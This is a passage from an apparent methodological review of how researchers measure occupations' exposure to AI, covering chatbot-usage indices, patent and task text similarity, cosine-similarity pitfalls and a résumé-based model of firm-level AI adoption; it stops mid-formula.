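*Working with AI*, a Microsoft study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), uses both methods. It matches conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks. The language model GPT-4o first summarises what the user wants and, separately, what the AI does, and rewords each summary four times. An embedding model then ranks the 332 activities by their average cosine similarity to the five phrasings. GPT-4o goes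 through the whole ranked list, 20 activities at a time, and decides whether each one matches. The embeddings determine only the order and grouping, so a low similarity score can't exclude an activity.

Tomlinson and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with human labels using kappa, a score on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.40 between the classifier and the human labellers, and only about 0.51 between two humans, because the boundaries between activities are unclear.

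Generic tasks cause a more systematic error. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick, Blandin and colleagues on data from OpenAI, in which more than 15% of chats were matched to the task "Edit written materials or documents". Only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Many people in other occupations also edit documents, but O\*NET doesn't list editing among their tasks, so their chats are attributed to the few occupations that do list it.

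The match also identifies the kind of work being done, not the occupation of the person doing it, and the two can differ widely. For the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other things.

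### The formula for observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory built their measure of observed exposure from Claude data for August and November 2025. The data include consumer conversations and traffic through the API, the connection that lets companies build Claude into their own software. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues write the score for a task as a product of three factors:

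$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{U_i \ge 100\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\beta_i \ge 0.5\} \times \alpha_i$$

$U_i$ is the number of work-related uses of Claude for task $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the task's Eloundou score, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Each bold **1** equals 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The last factor, $\alpha_i$, runs from 0.5 to 1. It gives full weight to automated use, in which Claude does the task with little human involvement, and half weight to augmentative use, in which a person works on the task with Claude.

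Take the customer service task of determining charges and arranging for billing, with invented numbers. Suppose the records contain 400 work-related uses, of which 60% are automated, and the Eloundou score is 1. Averaging the two weights gives an $\alpha$ of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The table changes one thing at a time:

| Case | Enough use? | Feasible? | $\alpha$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
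| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only 99 uses | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 40,000 uses | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Eloundou score of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Eloundou score of 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All use automated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All use augmentative | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Once a task passes the threshold, further use makes no difference. A task with an Eloundou score of 0.5, the half credit given for software that nobody has built, counts as much as one with a score of 1.

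An occupation's score is again a weighted average of its task scores, with each task weighted by its share of working time. If billing scored 0.8 and took a quarter of a representative's time, and every other task scored 0, the occupation would score 0.2. O\*NET doesn't directly record working time, so Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate it.

They acknowledge that every step involves judgement, including what counts as enough use and how much more weight to give automated use than augmentative use. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This supports the ranking but not the level of the scores, which would change if, for example, augmentative use got full weight.

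### Why it can't check the Eloundou ratings

Observed exposure can't independently test whether people use AI for the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed, because its second factor is 0 for every task with an Eloundou score of 0. If thousands of people used Claude for a task that GPT-4 had wrongly rated as unexposed, the measure would still record no exposure. The Eloundou ratings therefore can't produce a false negative against this benchmark, as Mouchel and colleagues point out.

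The previous section reported that the Eloundou ratings rank a task with recorded Claude use above one without it 77% of the time. Among tasks that pass the feasibility filter, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than chance, so much of the apparent agreement came from the filter.

The ratings do well on the unfiltered records, which are a fairer test. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, 97% of Claude use falls on tasks with an Eloundou score of at least 0.5, and 68% on tasks with a score of 1, though these groups contain only about 55% and 14% of all tasks. But a few very popular tasks, such as coding, can dominate a count of conversations. The ratings seem good at identifying the broad area where people use AI but poor at identifying the particular tasks within it.

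### The gap between feasible and observed coverage

Anthropic reports that language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, according to the Eloundou ratings, but observed exposure is only 33%. Some occupations have higher observed exposure, such as computer programmers (75%) and data entry keyers (67%). About 30% of US workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards.

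Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that the gap reflects the limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time people spend checking results. They expect it to close as adoption spreads. But some of the gap comes from the formula. If computing workers used Claude for every feasible task but always worked alongside it, their observed exposure would be about 47%. The measure also excludes work done with competing products. For both reasons, it doesn't show that two-thirds of computing work is untouched by AI.

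The measure can also overstate exposure, since a task would pass the threshold with 100 failed attempts as easily as with 100 successful ones. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic recalculated job exposure by weighting each task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance. Claude did well on a large part of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, among other occupations.

### Microsoft's applicability score

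Tomlinson and colleagues build success into their score from the start. It uses about 200,000 American conversations from January to September 2024, and for occupation $i$ it is

$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\{f_j \ge 0.0005\}\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of Copilot use that goes to work activity $j$, $c_j$ is the share of those conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, $s_j$ is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and $w_{ij}$ is the activity's importance to the occupation. An activity with 0.2% of use, a completion rate of 0.8, a scope share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 adds 0.1 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, then average the two.

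Media and communication workers have one of the highest average scores, at 0.38, and the group that includes customer service representatives scores 0.33. Home health aides and nursing assistants score 0.04. How high the scores are depends heavily on the 0.05% threshold, which Tomlinson and colleagues chose because it spreads out the scores across occupations. The scores are therefore better for comparing occupations than for estimating how much of a job AI can do.

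Microsoft's applicability score has an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with the Eloundou scores. This supports the Eloundou ratings better than observed exposure can, because Microsoft's formula does not use those ratings as a filter. However, one of the main Eloundou findings does not carry over, since applicability has a correlation of only 0.13 with pay. Tomlinson and colleagues think part of the difference arises because earlier studies did not weight occupations by employment.

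Average applicability rose over the nine months, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of activities. Another analysis of the same period found that individual users' range had narrowed, so the overall range probably widened because the mix of users changed. A score like this can therefore rise even if the AI does not improve.

### Whose conversations the records contain

An exposure score that depends on the volume of conversations combines what AI can do for an occupation with how many of an AI platform's users do that kind of work, a problem Yin and Ogut examine in detail. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment, but their tasks account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise use through the API. Food preparation and serving occupations make up 8.8% of employment, but their tasks account for 0.7% of conversations.

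They model the score $S$ that a platform gives to an occupation. In simpler notation, the model is

$$S = \psi X + \eta + u, \qquad \psi = \frac{\text{occupation's share of the platform's conversations}}{\text{occupation's share of employment}}$$

Here $X$ is the occupation's true exposure, $\eta$ covers differences between the tasks people bring to the platform and the tasks workers in the occupation do, and $u$ is random noise. For consumer Claude conversations, $\psi$ is 32 / 3.4, or about 9.4, in computing and 0.7 / 8.8, or about 0.08, in food preparation. If both had a true exposure of 0.5 and the other terms were zero, computing would score 4.7 and food preparation 0.04. More conversations from the same users would make these scores more precise but would not reduce the distortion.

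Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure measure matters by running the same difference-in-differences analysis with ten measures from Claude and Copilot data. They used survey records with 13.1 million observations of workers from 2015 to 2024, and compared outcomes before and after the end of 2022. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest for employment, 2.5 times for labour-force participation and 3.7 times for weekly wages.

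The results also depended on the date of the data. Exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with an employment decline of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest release of Claude consumer data, and 0.22 points using the latest. In the fourteen months between those releases, about 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut point to changes in Claude's user base, such as those following the launch of the programming tool Claude Code in March 2025.

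In all three releases that allow the comparison, consumer data from Claude gave negative, statistically significant estimates, while enterprise data gave positive ones. Both datasets come from the same company and use the same classifier, so Yin and Ogut attribute the difference in sign to the different users.

The positive estimates were not statistically significant, though, so they are compatible with no effect or a small negative one. They also seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that all ten main employment estimates are negative, since two of the ten measures use enterprise data. A formal test showed clear differences among the ten measures' estimates for participation and wages, but the result for employment was just short of significance. The evidence that estimates depend on the platform is good overall, but weaker for the employment figures that the paper emphasises.

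### Reweighting to the workforce

Since $\psi$ is known for every occupation, Yin and Ogut can divide each score by it. In the example, 4.7 / 9.4 and 0.04 / 0.08 both equal 0.5. The table shows how this changes their estimates. Each estimate is the percentage-point change associated with one standard deviation more exposure. The composite is their version of Massenkoff and McCrory's measure.

| Measure and outcome | Original | Reweighted | Reduction |
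|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-based composite, employment after 2022 | −0.139 | −0.010 | 93% |
| Copilot applicability, employment after 2022 | −0.191 | −0.110 | 42% |
| Claude-based composite, officially projected job growth, 2024–34 | −0.70 | −0.38 | 45% |

The first reweighted estimate is indistinguishable from zero, while the Copilot estimate remains statistically significant. Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely, so its correction should be smaller if the mix of users caused the problem.

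The last row concerns one of Massenkoff and McCrory's arguments for their measure, that it is associated with slower growth in the official job projections while the Eloundou score alone is not. Reweighting removes nearly half of that association. The estimate varies even more across other data sources, from −1.50 points with Copilot to +1.74 with ChatGPT, although the ChatGPT figure uses raw conversation shares and so doesn't measure quite the same thing. With data from a survey that asked workers whether they use AI in their jobs, the estimate is +1.67.

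Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range that contains the true effect. This assumes that if a platform attracts too many people from exposed occupations, it also attracts too much use for the exposed tasks within each occupation. Nobody can currently check this assumption, because no representative survey records how long workers spend on each O\*NET task.

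The correction is also open to doubt. Dividing by $\psi$ makes sense if a score rises in proportion to conversations, but in the formula for observed exposure, 40,000 uses count no more than 400 do. A computing task that has already reached the formula's ceiling would have its score divided by nine to correct for popularity that never raised it. Yin and Ogut describe the measure as weighting the Eloundou ratings by conversation shares, which is not how Massenkoff and McCrory define it. The rankings don't match either, since customer service representatives rise 145 places after reweighting but were already second in Massenkoff and McCrory's published list.

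Reweighting can also introduce the size of an occupation into its score. If a measure consists only of conversation shares, dividing by $\psi$ leaves only the occupation's share of employment, with no information about AI, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge. Their reweighted composite retains the Eloundou ratings, but its three highest-scoring occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations. The number of cashiers doesn't affect whether AI can do their tasks. The reductions of 42% to 93% are therefore better read as a sign that the results are fragile than as a measurement of the bias.

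### Non-users and displaced workers

Usage data are useful because they record behaviour, and they have corrected some of the raters' guesses. Handa and colleagues found less use in healthcare, and noticeably more in science, than Eloundou and colleagues had predicted. Surveys can't match this detail, because they rarely reach enough people in any one occupation. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously, so it can detect a change within days.

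Yin and Ogut reply that the records cover only users. Little recorded use in an occupation may mean that AI can't do the work, or that the workers can't get access to AI, use another product or haven't tried it yet. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund. If a platform-weighted ranking determined who got the money, 39% of it would go to occupations that don't count as exposed under the workforce-weighted ranking.

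Displaced workers no longer generate conversations about their old tasks. For example, an insurer might have ten claims clerks who each consult Claude 30 times a month about the same task, for a total of 300 uses. The insurer then buys an automated system from another company and dismisses eight of the clerks, leaving two who generate 60 uses a month. If these were the only records for the task, it would fall below the threshold of 100 and its observed exposure would drop to zero, even though AI had just replaced most of the people who did it.

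Massenkoff and McCrory's measure partly addresses this problem. If the new system ran on Claude, its API traffic would count as work-related use and get the higher weight given to automation, so the score could rise. But the same traffic would appear if the insurer had kept all ten clerks and given them other work.

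## What similar wording shows about substitution

Text similarity, like records of AI use, can't show whether a tool replaced an insurer's claims clerks or helped them. For their AI Occupational Capability Index, Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada turned more than 19,000 job tasks and 338 AI capabilities into vectors, compared the two sets, and took the scores as measures of how well AI can perform each task. But a high score only shows that two texts are about the same activity.

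To conclude from similar wording that a worker is replaceable, researchers also have to know that the technology does the task instead of helping with it, that it works under real job conditions, and that the employer can use it legally and save money by doing so. Even then, the employer might keep everyone, because cheaper work can attract more customers. Researchers also have to show that a score measures exposure in the first place, as Mouchel and colleagues argue.

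### Tools and replacements in the same words

Kogan and colleagues count the DNA-copying method in US patent 4,683,202, "Process for amplifying nucleic acid sequences", as labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians. The patent's text most closely matches biochemists' tasks among non-routine tasks and technicians' tasks among routine ones.

The cosine score is positive in both cases and does not distinguish them. The difference comes from Kogan and colleagues' "operating assumption" about routine and non-routine tasks. That assumption may be wrong for this patent, because a technician can use the process as a tool just as a biochemist can.

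The same team once interpreted similarity differently. In *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (2019), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues did not divide tasks into routine and non-routine. In the abstract of the July 2022 version, they wrote that the measure "primarily identifies labor-saving innovations". In another version of the abstract, they described a mixture of labour-saving innovations and technologies that may require skills existing workers lack.

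Kogan and colleagues also sorted tasks by the experience they require, treating low-experience tasks as the ones that machines take over. About 30% of the non-routine tasks needed little experience, and nearly 19% of the routine ones needed a lot. Since 62% of all tasks were routine, the experience rule and the routine rule disagree on about 0.62 × 0.19 + 0.38 × 0.30, or 23%, of tasks. A patent matched to one of those tasks would be labelled labour-saving under one rule and labour-augmenting under the other.

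Checking the patent labels against changes in employment gives good evidence that the labels are right on average across thousands of patents, but it doesn't show that any particular patent is labelled correctly.

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the human's part in each task directly. Execution means producing a first version of the output, such as drafting an invoice, and evaluation means judging whether the output is correct. Gan scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements this way. In an audit of 200 random tasks, the execution score correlated at 0.81 with the average score from four human coders, although the coders often disagreed with one another.

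This distinction bears more directly on substitution than similarity does, but it still relies on the assumption that AI takes over execution and leaves evaluation to people. Gan finds that employment has grown more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations since 2012, with no break after 2022, so these results don't confirm that assumption for recent AI. The score also adds only modest predictive power to the evaluation activities O\*NET already lists.

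*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) reports that existing indices already partly distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. It applies principal component analysis to 11 exposure indices to find the few dimensions that account for most of their variation. The first dimension, general relevance to cognitive work, accounts for 62% of the variation. The second accounts for about 15% and separates the indices that the paper classes as measures of augmentation from those it classes as measures of substitution.

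One of the supposed substitution measures, the Eloundou score for direct exposure, is based on whether a language model halves the time a task takes, not on whether the worker is still needed. The second dimension may partly separate tasks that need extra software from tasks that don't.

### AI exposure or cognitive work

A score could also reflect some other feature of jobs that is correlated with AI exposure. Rai tested this across 773 occupations by correlating three exposure measures with simple indices of the cognitive and manual ability each occupation requires. The table gives the results.

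| | Felten index | Eloundou (GPT-4 ratings) | Webb's patent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Felten index | 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Eloundou | 0.86 | 1 | −0.03 |

The Felten and Eloundou measures had strong negative correlations with manual ability (−0.91 and −0.83) but much weaker ones with a standard index of routine work (−0.33 and −0.30). Rai concludes that these two measures largely capture an occupation's cognitive content under a new name, and that Webb's does not. The AI applications behind the Felten index pick out nearly the same occupations, since a single dimension accounts for about 88% of their variation.

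This matters when researchers use the scores to explain pay or employment. If interest rates rose and firms dismissed office staff of every kind, occupations with high exposure scores would lose jobs even if no firm used AI. In Rai's data, occupations with higher Felten or Eloundou scores pay more, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores pay less. Other researchers had reported that the pay of more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before ChatGPT appeared, but this pattern almost vanishes once Rai controls for cognitive content.

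Rai recommends including this control in every study that uses such scores. It would prevent a general slump in office work from being mistaken for an effect of AI, but it could also hide a real effect. Language models apply mainly to cognitive work, so an accurate exposure score should correlate with cognitive content. With a correlation of 0.85, the cognitive index accounts for 72% of the variation in the Felten index, leaving only 28% for detecting an effect. If AI reduced pay equally in all cognitive jobs, the control would remove the whole effect. Rai's results therefore show that the scores can't easily separate AI from other influences on desk jobs, but not that the scores fail to measure AI.

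Webb's measure is not necessarily better because it is unrelated to cognitive content, since random numbers would be unrelated too. Rai acknowledges that nobody has tested whether Webb's scores measure what they should.

Combining several measures doesn't solve the problem either. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) divides exposure scores into two groups, averages each group, and estimates the size of the effect on an outcome as

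$$|\hat\beta| = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{Y1}\,\sigma_{Y2}}{\sigma_{12}}}$$

where $\sigma_{Y1}$ and $\sigma_{Y2}$ are the covariances of the outcome with the two averages and $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance between the averages. Errors peculiar to one group drop out, which makes this a good remedy for noise. But suppose both averages equal true exposure plus cognitive content, each with a variance of 1 and unrelated to the other. If pay falls by 0.5 for each unit of cognitive content and AI has no effect, then $\sigma_{Y1}$ and $\sigma_{Y2}$ are both −0.5 and $\sigma_{12}$ is 2. The formula gives an effect of about 0.35, all of it spurious. The paper warns that errors common to the sources can bias the estimate in this way.

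### What task descriptions leave out

A program may be able to write the same report as a radiologist, but a hospital may still need a licensed doctor to sign it and take responsibility for mistakes. O\*NET's task statements rarely mention such requirements. The database rates working conditions separately, so a measure that compares only task texts leaves out those ratings.

*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* examines how those conditions relate to exposure across 754 occupations, which cover 92% of US employment. It combines 21 O\*NET ratings into one score, on which higher values mean worse conditions. The ratings concern hazards and protective equipment, outdoor work and unpleasant surroundings, and repetition and lack of discretion. The table shows how many standard deviations the score changes when exposure is one standard deviation higher.

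| Comparison | Eloundou (GPT-4 ratings) | Felten index |
|---|---|---|
| Across all occupations | −0.674 | −0.793 |
| Within the same broad occupational group | −0.350 | −0.528 |
| Within the same group, adjusting for physical demands, preparation and pay | −0.095 | −0.186 |

Jobs more exposed to AI have better working conditions, mostly because they are less physical. In the 736 occupations with complete data, adjusting for physical demands alone changed the Eloundou estimate from −0.343 to −0.093. After the full adjustment, the Felten estimate was still statistically distinguishable from zero, but the Eloundou estimate was not. The exposure scores therefore contain little information about working conditions beyond whether a job is desk work or physical work.

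About 41 million people work in the 286 occupations that have worse conditions than the median and low exposure on both measures. They include construction labourers, who score highest on dirty conditions, and housekeeping cleaners, who score highest on dull ones. Robots or scheduling software could still affect these workers, because neither index covers those technologies. Even in occupations with high exposure, AI may not improve conditions. For example, a system that plans a lorry driver's route would leave the dangers of driving unchanged.

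The study shows that the scores omit working conditions, but it doesn't test whether those conditions protect workers from displacement. Researchers who adjust their scores for such barriers have to assume they do. For example, Pizzinelli and colleagues combine the Felten index with O\*NET's working conditions and preparation levels to estimate where AI is more likely to complement workers.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lowers the scores of occupations with interpersonal, regulatory or physical barriers to automation. Postal service clerks rank 16th on the Felten index but 159th on the adjusted one, and travel agents fall to 175th. It is hard to accept the travel agents' lower rank as evidence that their jobs are safe, since customers were moving to booking websites long before AI agents existed. Most occupations move less, and the new ranking has a correlation of 0.84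 with the Felten index. The paper presents this agreement as confirmation, but it may only mean that both measures identify cognitive jobs, and it can't show whether the deductions are the right size.

*The OECD AI Exposure Measure* instead compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. A smaller gap means higher exposure. The gaps are smallest in routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that follow explicit rules, whereas many recent indices rank analytical and managerial work among the most exposed. Including social and physical requirements makes a job less likely to score high just because its description involves a lot of language. The measure still leaves out licences, because they are legal requirements rather than capabilities.

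### Refreshing old task lists

Even complete occupation descriptions go out of date, and so do assessments of the technology. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, report that O\*NET has an average of only 71 survey responses per occupation, all from a single point in time. The oldest entries in the version they used were from 2006. The Eloundou scores concern a model of GPT-4's generation, and the AI company Cohere (2026) notes that the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and proposals in the US Senate have all cited them.

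Job advertisements are a more current source. Meisenbacher and colleagues extracted tasks from 155 million of them, covering 2015 to 2025. A small language model first picked out the sentences that describe tasks. An embedding model then found the O\*NET task closest to each sentence, and the researchers kept the match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. They could then count, month by month, how often employers in an occupation asked for each task.

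The method shows whether known tasks become more or less common, but it can't identify new tasks because it matches sentences only to existing O\*NET statements. If an insurer advertised for someone to check an AI system's decisions on claims, the sentence might score below 0.90 and drop out of the data. It might also match an existing statement about reviewing claims, in which case the change in the job would be missed.

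Advertisements also over-represent large firms and highly educated workers. Employers write them to attract applicants, so they may leave out much of the job. One advertisement may stand for several vacancies or none.

Old task lists may damage some measures more than others. Gan found the execution score reproducible across editions of O\*NET, but part of that stability may come from entries that didn't change between editions.

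### Why nearly everything looks similar

Meisenbacher and colleagues needed such a high cut-off because even unrelated texts can have high cosine scores. The cause is the common components that Seegmiller and colleagues point to in word vectors, and averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose each word's vector consists of a part $m$ that all words share and a part of its own, and that the words' own parts are unrelated. For two texts of $n$ words each, with no related words, the expected similarity is roughly

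$$\cos \approx \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of a word's own part. The shared part survives averaging, while the words' own parts tend to cancel out. If $\lVert m \rVert^2$ is 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 4, two unrelated texts of four words score 0.5 and two of 36 words score 0.9. Weighting rare words more heavily helps, but a long patent can still seem closer to every occupation than a short one does.

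Word frequency also distorts similarity scores. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports that, across 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning, similarity fell by about 0.01 each time a word's frequency doubled. At that rate, a word a thousand times as common would score about 0.1 lower with no difference in meaning.

One response is to penalise high average similarity during training. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) finds that such a penalty shifts the average of the vectors but doesn't spread them more evenly across directions, so a lower average similarity doesn't prove that the vector space is better.

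The more common response is to use a cut-off, such as the 80th percentile that Kogan and colleagues use. This cut-off always keeps a fifth of the patent-occupation pairs, however weakly they match. With about 700 occupations, the average patent would stay linked to 140 of them for each type of task, and many of these links would have scores near zero.

Checking matches by hand gives a better reason for choosing a cut-off. Meisenbacher and colleagues checked task matches this way and found that 7 of 165 above 0.90 were wrong, compared with 65 of 90 below it. They later had three language models judge a much larger sample. The table shows the percentage of matches that one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted. The skill matches link sentences to ESCO skills and were made with a larger embedding model.

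| Cosine similarity | Task matches accepted | Skill matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.87 | 40% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 97% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 90% | 99% |

A score of 0.85 usually indicates a wrong match in one column and a right one in the other, so a cut-off that works for one model and set of texts may not work for another. From the larger test, Meisenbacher and colleagues estimate that 85% of the task matches they keep are correct, noticeably fewer than the hand check suggested, and that they lose 44% of the correct matches. Audited cut-offs make the matches more reliable, but the auditors confirm only that two sentences describe the same task, which is the first step towards showing substitution.

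### When cosine scores are arbitrary

More fundamentally, some cosine scores are partly arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied models trained to make the dot product of two vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula, match the data. Different sets of vectors can give exactly the same dot products but very different cosines.

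Imagine a model that predicts how much two occupations use a skill. Stretching one position in the occupation vectors and shrinking the same position in the skill vector leaves both predictions unchanged:

| Occupation A | Occupation B | Skill | Predictions for A and B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0.8 |
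| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (3, ⅓) | 4 and 2 | −0.8 |

The data can't determine which row is right, so the two occupations may look unrelated, alike or opposed. Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models with one common type of penalty on large values. With another common penalty, the cosines are unique, though not necessarily meaningful. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep neural networks but did not prove they occur.

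The problem could affect the patent measures, because their word vectors come from GloVe, which is also trained using dot products. Its training formula allows the same stretching and shrinking. However, Seegmiller and colleagues report that retraining GloVe gives very similar distances between words, so training seems to produce much the same scale each time. That makes the scores repeatable, but it doesn't show that the scale is the best one for comparing meanings.

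Steck and colleagues suggest training the model directly on cosine similarity, or standardising the data before training. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, agrees that the fault is real but attributes it to the training method. If training keeps every vector at length 1, it can no longer stretch positions arbitrarily. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards does not fix the problem, because the stretching has already changed their directions.

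Bouhsine's proof misses cases in which stretching one position and shrinking another leaves a vector's length unchanged. This can happen with a few vectors but is very unlikely once there are more vectors than positions, so the remedy should work for a full set of occupations.

According to Bouhsine, sentence transformers already use this remedy. Two of Labor Space's three loss functions also work with cosines directly, which should give it some protection. Training of this kind gives a cosine score a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on the training pairs. To score substitution, a model would need examples of technologies paired with the workers they replaced, and of technologies that workers kept using as tools.

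## From exposed tasks to demand for workers

An occupation can grow even when software replaces people in one of its tasks. The employer needs fewer hours of work for that task, which reduces demand for the workers. But the workers can spend the time saved on their other tasks, which makes them more productive there. And if the employer's costs fall, it may win customers and hire more people, including in the occupation whose task it automated.

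Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) estimate all of these effects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. Three of the four economists also worked on the patent measure, but here they start from how individual firms use AI.

### Finding AI applications in résumés

People who build AI systems for an employer have a reason to list them on their résumés, since it helps them find their next job. Hampole and colleagues searched the online résumés of American professionals for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural net", and found about 562,000 relevant positions. They then used Llama 3.1, a language model, to extract each AI system's purpose and delete vague phrases and tool names. About 1.06 million applications remained after a final clean-up.

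One JP Morgan employee, for example, described leading work on "risk and fraud forecasting models in auto, card, and home lending businesses". Llama turned this into a short statement about forecasting risk and fraud in lending. An embedding model then compared the statement with about 20,000 O\*NET tasks. The closest match was preparing reports on the risk involved in lending money, which is a task of credit analysts.

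Hampole and colleagues count a task as exposed to an application if their cosine similarity is in the top 5% of all pairs. For task $j$ at firm $f$ in year $t$, they calculate

$$\xi_{j,f,t} = \frac{\text{number of the firm's AI applications that match task } j}{N_{f,t}}, \qquad \text{exposure} = \xi_{j,f,t} \times \log(1 + N_{f,t})$$

where $N_{f,t}$ is the number of AI applications the firm has in use. Suppose a bank has 200 applications and 30 of them match a credit analyst's task. Then $\xi$ is 0.15 and exposure is 0.15 × log(201), or about 0.80. At a retailer with 200 applications, mostly for pricing and stock control, only two might match, which gives 0.05. The measure therefore varies between firms and between years, from 2010 to 2023, even for people with the same job title.

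This cut-off, like the one in the patent measure, can let in poor matches, but Hampole and colleagues also checked whether the matches indicate substitution. They used job advertisements to see which skills a firm asked for over the following five years. Within the same occupation, firm and year, a one-standard-deviation increase in a task's exposure reduced the share of skills related to that task by about 2%. (The estimate was 4.5% in the first version of the paper, from February 2025.) Employers' later behaviour is better evidence of substitution than similar wording, although a firm might also stop listing a skill because it assumes applicants have it.

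Résumés don't show AI that a firm buys from outside. But when firms are grouped by sector and size, the share with at least one AI developer has a correlation of 0.9 with the share that report using AI in a Census Bureau survey.

### Mean exposure and concentration

In Hampole and colleagues' model, AI's direct effect on an occupation within a firm depends on the mean exposure of the occupation's tasks and on how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them. A basic customer service chatbot can do a little of nearly everything a representative does, so the representative has no unaffected task to switch to. By contrast, software that files expense reports takes over one task and leaves people more time for the rest of their work.

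If $\varepsilon_j$ is the improvement in the technology for task $j$, measured as the fall in the logarithm of its quality-adjusted price, and $a_j$ is the task's share of the occupation's importance, the two quantities are

$$m = \sum_j a_j \varepsilon_j, \qquad C = \sum_j a_j (\varepsilon_j - m)^2$$

and the change in the occupation's employment $N$ at the firm is approximately

$$\Delta \log N \approx \zeta\,\eta_m\, m + \frac{\zeta}{2\beta}\,\eta_o^2\, C + \text{effects of firm growth} + \text{economy-wide effects}$$

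Here $\zeta$ measures how readily workers move to better-paid jobs, and a small $\beta$ means that they can easily shift time between tasks. The other two coefficients are

$$\eta_m = -\frac{s(\nu - \chi)}{\zeta + \nu s + \chi(1-s)}, \qquad \eta_o = -\frac{s\beta(\nu - \psi)}{1 - \beta + \beta(\nu s + \psi(1-s))}$$

where $s$ is capital's share of the cost of a task, $\nu$ is how easily software replaces labour within a task, $\psi$ is how easily one task can stand in for another, and $\chi$ is how strongly the firm turns to an occupation's output when it gets cheaper.

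Hampole and colleagues illustrate the model with $\nu$ = 3, $\chi$ = 2, $\psi$ = 0.5, $\zeta$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5. If capital's share is also one half, the direct effect is −0.143$m$ + 0.207$C$. The table shows this effect for two invented occupations, each with two equally important tasks.

| Occupation | Improvement in each task | Mean | Concentration | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
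| Spread | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −5.7% |
| Concentrated | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −2.4% |
| Spread, technology twice as good | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −11.4% |
| Concentrated, technology twice as good | 1.6 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | +1.8% |

The two occupations always have the same mean, but the concentrated one loses less at first and then grows. Doubling the improvement doubles the loss from substitution and quadruples the gain from shifting time. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so the last two rows are rough.

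Hampole and colleagues apply the model to data by replacing $\varepsilon_j$ with $\xi$, the share of the firm's applications that match the task, and multiplying both quantities by log(1 + $N_{f,t}$). Text matches are again a proxy for prices. Telemarketers and sales managers have similar mean exposure to software that automates customer service, but the sales managers' exposure is more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

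### Estimates from university hiring networks

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could be misleading, because AI users tend to be large and productive, and large firms usually grow more slowly. Hampole and colleagues therefore use an instrument based on where firms recruit. For example, the banks BNY Mellon and State Street do similar business, but from 2005 to 2009 BNY Mellon recruited mainly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, and State Street in New England. If universities in one region later produced more AI developers, the bank that had recruited there could adopt AI more cheaply.

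The instrument predicts the share of a firm's workers who develop AI:

$$p_{f,t} = \sum_u w_{u,f}\, g_{u,t}$$

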